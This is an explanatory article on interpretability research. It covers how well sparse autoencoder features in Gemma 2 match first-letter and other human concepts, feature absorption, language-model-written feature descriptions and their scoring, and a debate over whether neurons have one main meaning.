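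"Snowy street" passes the same test because it is the only picture on which all three units fire. Zhang and colleagues call a set closed if it comes back unchanged. They take the idea from formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that studies which objects share which attributes. Of the 16 possible sets of these four pictures, only four are closed: the snowy street alone, the two streets, the three pale scenes, and all four pictures. The dictionary has a unit for pale scenes even though nobody requested one.

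Closure covers only the pictures in the table, so it tests separation. A closed concept could stop being closed if someone added a picture of a salt flat.

The exact rule is also too strict for real activations, because a single missed example disqualifies a unit. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to pairs of nested concepts in Gemma 2, such as vocabulary entries that start with "st" and entries that start with "s", the larger concept had no usable unit in 96% of cases.

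### First letters in Gemma 2

Their study of first letters therefore relaxed the rule from all of a concept to 70% of it. The study used 168,964 entries from Gemma 2's vocabulary. The researchers put two lines of worked examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", before each entry and recorded the activations after the twelfth layer. They ran 36 SAEs on these activations, half ReLU and half Top-K, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features and six levels of sparsity for each size. They chose features on 80% of the entries and scored them on the rest.

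For each letter, they kept the feature that fired on the fewest entries among those that met the 70% rule. If even that feature fired on more than half the vocabulary, they recorded the letter as having no unit. A feature matched its letter if it still fired on at least 70% of the letter's entries in the test data and at least 70% of its firings belonged to the letter.

The 26 letters and 36 SAEs gave 936 pairs to check. Only 5% were matches (9% for Top-K and 2% for ReLU), and most of these involved the letters b, h, f, g and a. In another 55%, the feature held the letter and no other, but was much too broad. Its median recall was 0.97, and it fired on 2.7 times as many entries as the letter has. A feature with exactly those two values would have a precision of 0.36 and an F1 of 0.52. In the remaining pairs, the feature usually also held a second letter, or the letter had no unit.

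When the researchers chose the feature with the highest F1 for each letter instead of preferring the smallest, they got the same feature in 63% of pairs, and the share of matches was still 5%. The preference for the smallest feature therefore doesn't explain the low match rate.

Most of the false positives have the letter close to the start, such as "getBean" and "listBox" for b. The false negatives are mostly non-English words. The b feature misses Indonesian verbs that begin with "ber-", and the m feature misses those that begin with forms of "meN-". A linear classifier trained on the same activations also does badly on many of the missed entries, which suggests that the model encodes their first letter weakly, so a better dictionary might not recover them.

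Zhang and colleagues also ran a version of the two-way check on 1,628 human concepts, including letters, prefixes and lists of words such as weekdays. They matched each concept to its feature, then found the smallest human concept that contained at least 70% of that feature's firings. This returned the original concept for 6% of letters and 0.3% of concepts overall. It returned a broader concept for another 37.5%, and never a narrower one. The prefix "tw" shows one way the human hierarchy breaks down. In one SAE, the smallest feature that covers it is the feature for w, which fires on entries with w near the start. Only 6% of that feature's firings fall inside the feature for t, although every "tw" word starts with t.

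This is one task on isolated vocabulary entries, so it can reveal only features that respond to single words and their spelling. The researchers set the 70% threshold by hand and added the letter-position tests after seeing the first results. "The letter near the start" is therefore a good hypothesis about these features, worth testing on another model.

### Scoring a written description

When no ready-made label fits, researchers usually have a language model write one. In 2023, Steven Bills and co-workers at OpenAI showed GPT-4 the texts that most strongly activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL and asked for a short description. Later that year, Jing Huang and co-workers tested these descriptions by treating each one as a claim that the neuron fires on all texts that refer to the concept and on no others. They found high error rates even among the descriptions with the best scores.

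Some automated tests can detect a description that is too broad but not one that is too narrow. For example, *SAEExplainer* tests a description by generating sentences from it. "Huskies" would pass this test as a description of the dog unit, because the unit fires on every husky.

Zhang and colleagues measured both errors. They gave the language model Claude Haiku 5.5 a sample of 30 entries on which a feature fires and 30 on which it doesn't, matched for length, frequency and whether they were English words. The model wrote a rule of at most 20 words or answered that there was no clear pattern. In a separate query, they gave the model only the rule and had it pick out the held-out entries that satisfied the rule.

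One rule, for the feature chosen for the letter b, had an F1 of 0.93 on held-out samples but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. F1 passed Oikarinen and colleagues' tests, so the problem lies in the balanced sample, as it did for "contains the letter". A rule that applies to 93% of the entries on which a feature fires and to 7% of the others has an F1 of 0.93 on a sample with 100 entries of each kind. If the feature fires on 5% of the vocabulary, the same rule has an F1 of 0.57 on the whole vocabulary, because the other entries it applies to outnumber all the entries on which the feature fires.

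The letter features are not unusually hard to describe. When the researchers drew features at random, the language model wrote a rule for 79% of them, but only 26% passed a held-out test. Passing required the share of the feature's entries the rule applied to and the share of other entries it excluded to average at least 75%.

Rules tended to describe the core of a feature and leave out the rest. This was clearest in 40 pairs of features where the broader feature fired on most of what the narrower one fired on, as a feature for news media did with features for Reuters and CNN. All the broader features in these pairs fired on less than 1% of the vocabulary.

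| Entries | Share to which the broader feature's rule applied |
|---|---|
| Those on which the narrower feature fires | 81% |
| Those on which only the broader feature fires | 35% |
| Those on which neither fires | 2% |

The middle row shows that the rules were too narrow, since they left out nearly two thirds of the broader feature's other firings. The last row is less reassuring than it looks, because these features are so rare. A rule that wrongly applied to 2% of the other entries could not have an F1 above about 0.5, even if it caught every firing.

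### Absorption as a missed example

Some of a feature's false negatives come from feature absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. In feature absorption, a more specific feature fires in place of a general one. The reconstruction stays almost as accurate because the specific feature's direction includes part of the general feature's direction.

In one Top-K SAE with about 4,000 features, the feature for s has a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.77. It misses 682 test entries that start with s. Zhang and colleagues counted 486 of these as absorbed, meaning that a linear classifier identifies the first letter, none of the letter's main features fires, and another feature carries much of the letter's direction. One feature accounts for 306 of the absorbed entries, or about 10 percentage points of recall. It fires on "stasis" and "STOR", but also on "isStatic" and "RestController",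 so it seems to respond to the letters "st" anywhere in a word. Only 56% of its firings are on entries that start with s.

The regions of the "st" feature and the s feature overlap, and neither contains the other. The "st" feature is therefore not a child of the s feature, though absorption is often described as a child concept taking over from its parent. Almost all of the 7,067 absorbing features that the researchers found overlapped the general feature in this way, and none lay inside it. This makes the false negatives hard to repair, because counting the concept as present when either feature fires would recover "stasis" but add "RestController" as a false positive.

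Letting more features fire at once also reduces absorption, but it makes the general feature less precise. These are averages over the 26 letters for Top-K SAEs with about 65,000 features:

| Features active per entry | Letter's entries on which only a narrower feature fires | Precision of the main feature | F1 of the main feature | Letters for which it fires on at least half the entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
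| 40 | 35% | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.3 |
| 160 | 4% | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| 640 | 0% | 0.16 | 0.19 | 8.9 |

At 40 active features, the main feature misses many examples of its letter, and at 640 it fires on about nine letters. The same SAE design can appear to have an absorption problem or a polysemanticity problem, depending on how many features are active. A claim about how well an SAE represents letters means little unless it includes that number.

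In a Top-K SAE, the general feature usually still has a positive score on the entries where only a narrower feature fires. At K = 20, it had one on 85% to 96% of them. But at K = 80 and above, its median rank was between 500 and 2,900, so a slightly larger K would seldom make it fire.

Across all the SAEs, absorption accounted for only 19% of the entries that a letter's feature missed. In ReLU SAEs with fewer than about 50 active features, the main features fired on only 9% to 70% of their letter's entries, and usually no other feature fired in their place. A researcher who finds low recall should therefore check what else fires on the missed examples before attributing the misses to absorption.

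### Patterns that people have not named

If a unit matches every label on the list poorly, it may respond to a mixture of concepts, or the list may lack the right one. In 2025, John Hewitt and co-workers argued that people and machines share some concepts, while others belong only to people or only to machines. They proposed inventing words for concepts that lack them and having a language model learn these words as new entries in its vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues suggest that closed sets without a human label, like the three pale scenes, are natural candidates for such words.

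In an October 2026 essay, "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata made the stronger claim that most neurons have one main meaning. He argued that researchers had misread the best-known evidence against this. His leading example is the neuron in InceptionV1 that fires on cats and cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he found that it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes reduce its activation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it fires on pool tables, but not on a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

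In 2023, Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. In Qwen3-32B, a larger and newer model, his preliminary estimate is that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the work an important update but warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. The 70% figure depends much more on what counts as one meaning than on sampling error, since the standard error with 500 neurons is only about two percentage points.

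According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. One language neuron responds to "iy", then to "diy", then to "do it yourself". Cammarata sees these as related offshoots that grew from a single pattern during training. A critic could reply that if enough offshoots are allowed, any set of inputs would count as one concept, so the claim that a unit tracks a concept could never be wrong.

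The objection works against anyone who calls a unit's own activation region a concept, but it is weaker if they have to put the concept into words. A vocabulary of 168,964 entries has 2^168,964 subsets, while a language of 50,000 words has fewer than 2^313 phrases of up to 20 words, so almost no subset can be described exactly in 20 words or fewer. The low pass rate for random features shows that such descriptions often fail in practice too.

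Brevity doesn't rule out lists, however, since "cats or cars" is shorter than any account of pointed contours. The V shape has the advantage of predicting responses that "cats or cars" doesn't, such as those to flames and pool tables. The published examples point towards the V shape but don't give error rates. A fair test would fix the description first, then count how often the unit fails to respond to V shapes without cats or cars, and how often it responds to cats and cars photographed from angles that hide the V.

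Splitting the neuron with an SAE would not show whether it detects one concept or several. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that SAEs can divide some polysemantic neurons in the network's early layers into features closer to a single meaning. But an SAE might divide a genuine V detector into one feature for cats' faces and another for the fronts of cars, just as a larger dictionary might split "dog" into breeds.

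Rules written for unnamed patterns have sometimes predicted held-out samples well. Zhang and colleagues took 120 pairs of features that fired together at least five times as often as chance, and had a language model write a rule describing the entries on which both fired. For 37 pairs, the rule had an F1 above 0.7 on held-out samples. In 7 of these, the language model had found nothing in common between the two features. In one such pair, one feature fired on forms of "add" and its translations, and the other on verbs of arranging and sorting. Together they picked out verbs meaning add, insert, attach, remove or delete, with an F1 of 0.94. These scores come from the kind of sample that inflated the score of the rule for b, so the true fit is probably looser. Six of the 120 pairs had no describable pattern, including some whose features fired together 18 times as often as chance.

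A good description still doesn't show that the network learned the concept. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that SAEs produce seemingly interpretable features even from language models with random weights. Anyone claiming to have found machine concepts should therefore run the same naming procedure on an untrained copy of the network and report how many of its units pass.
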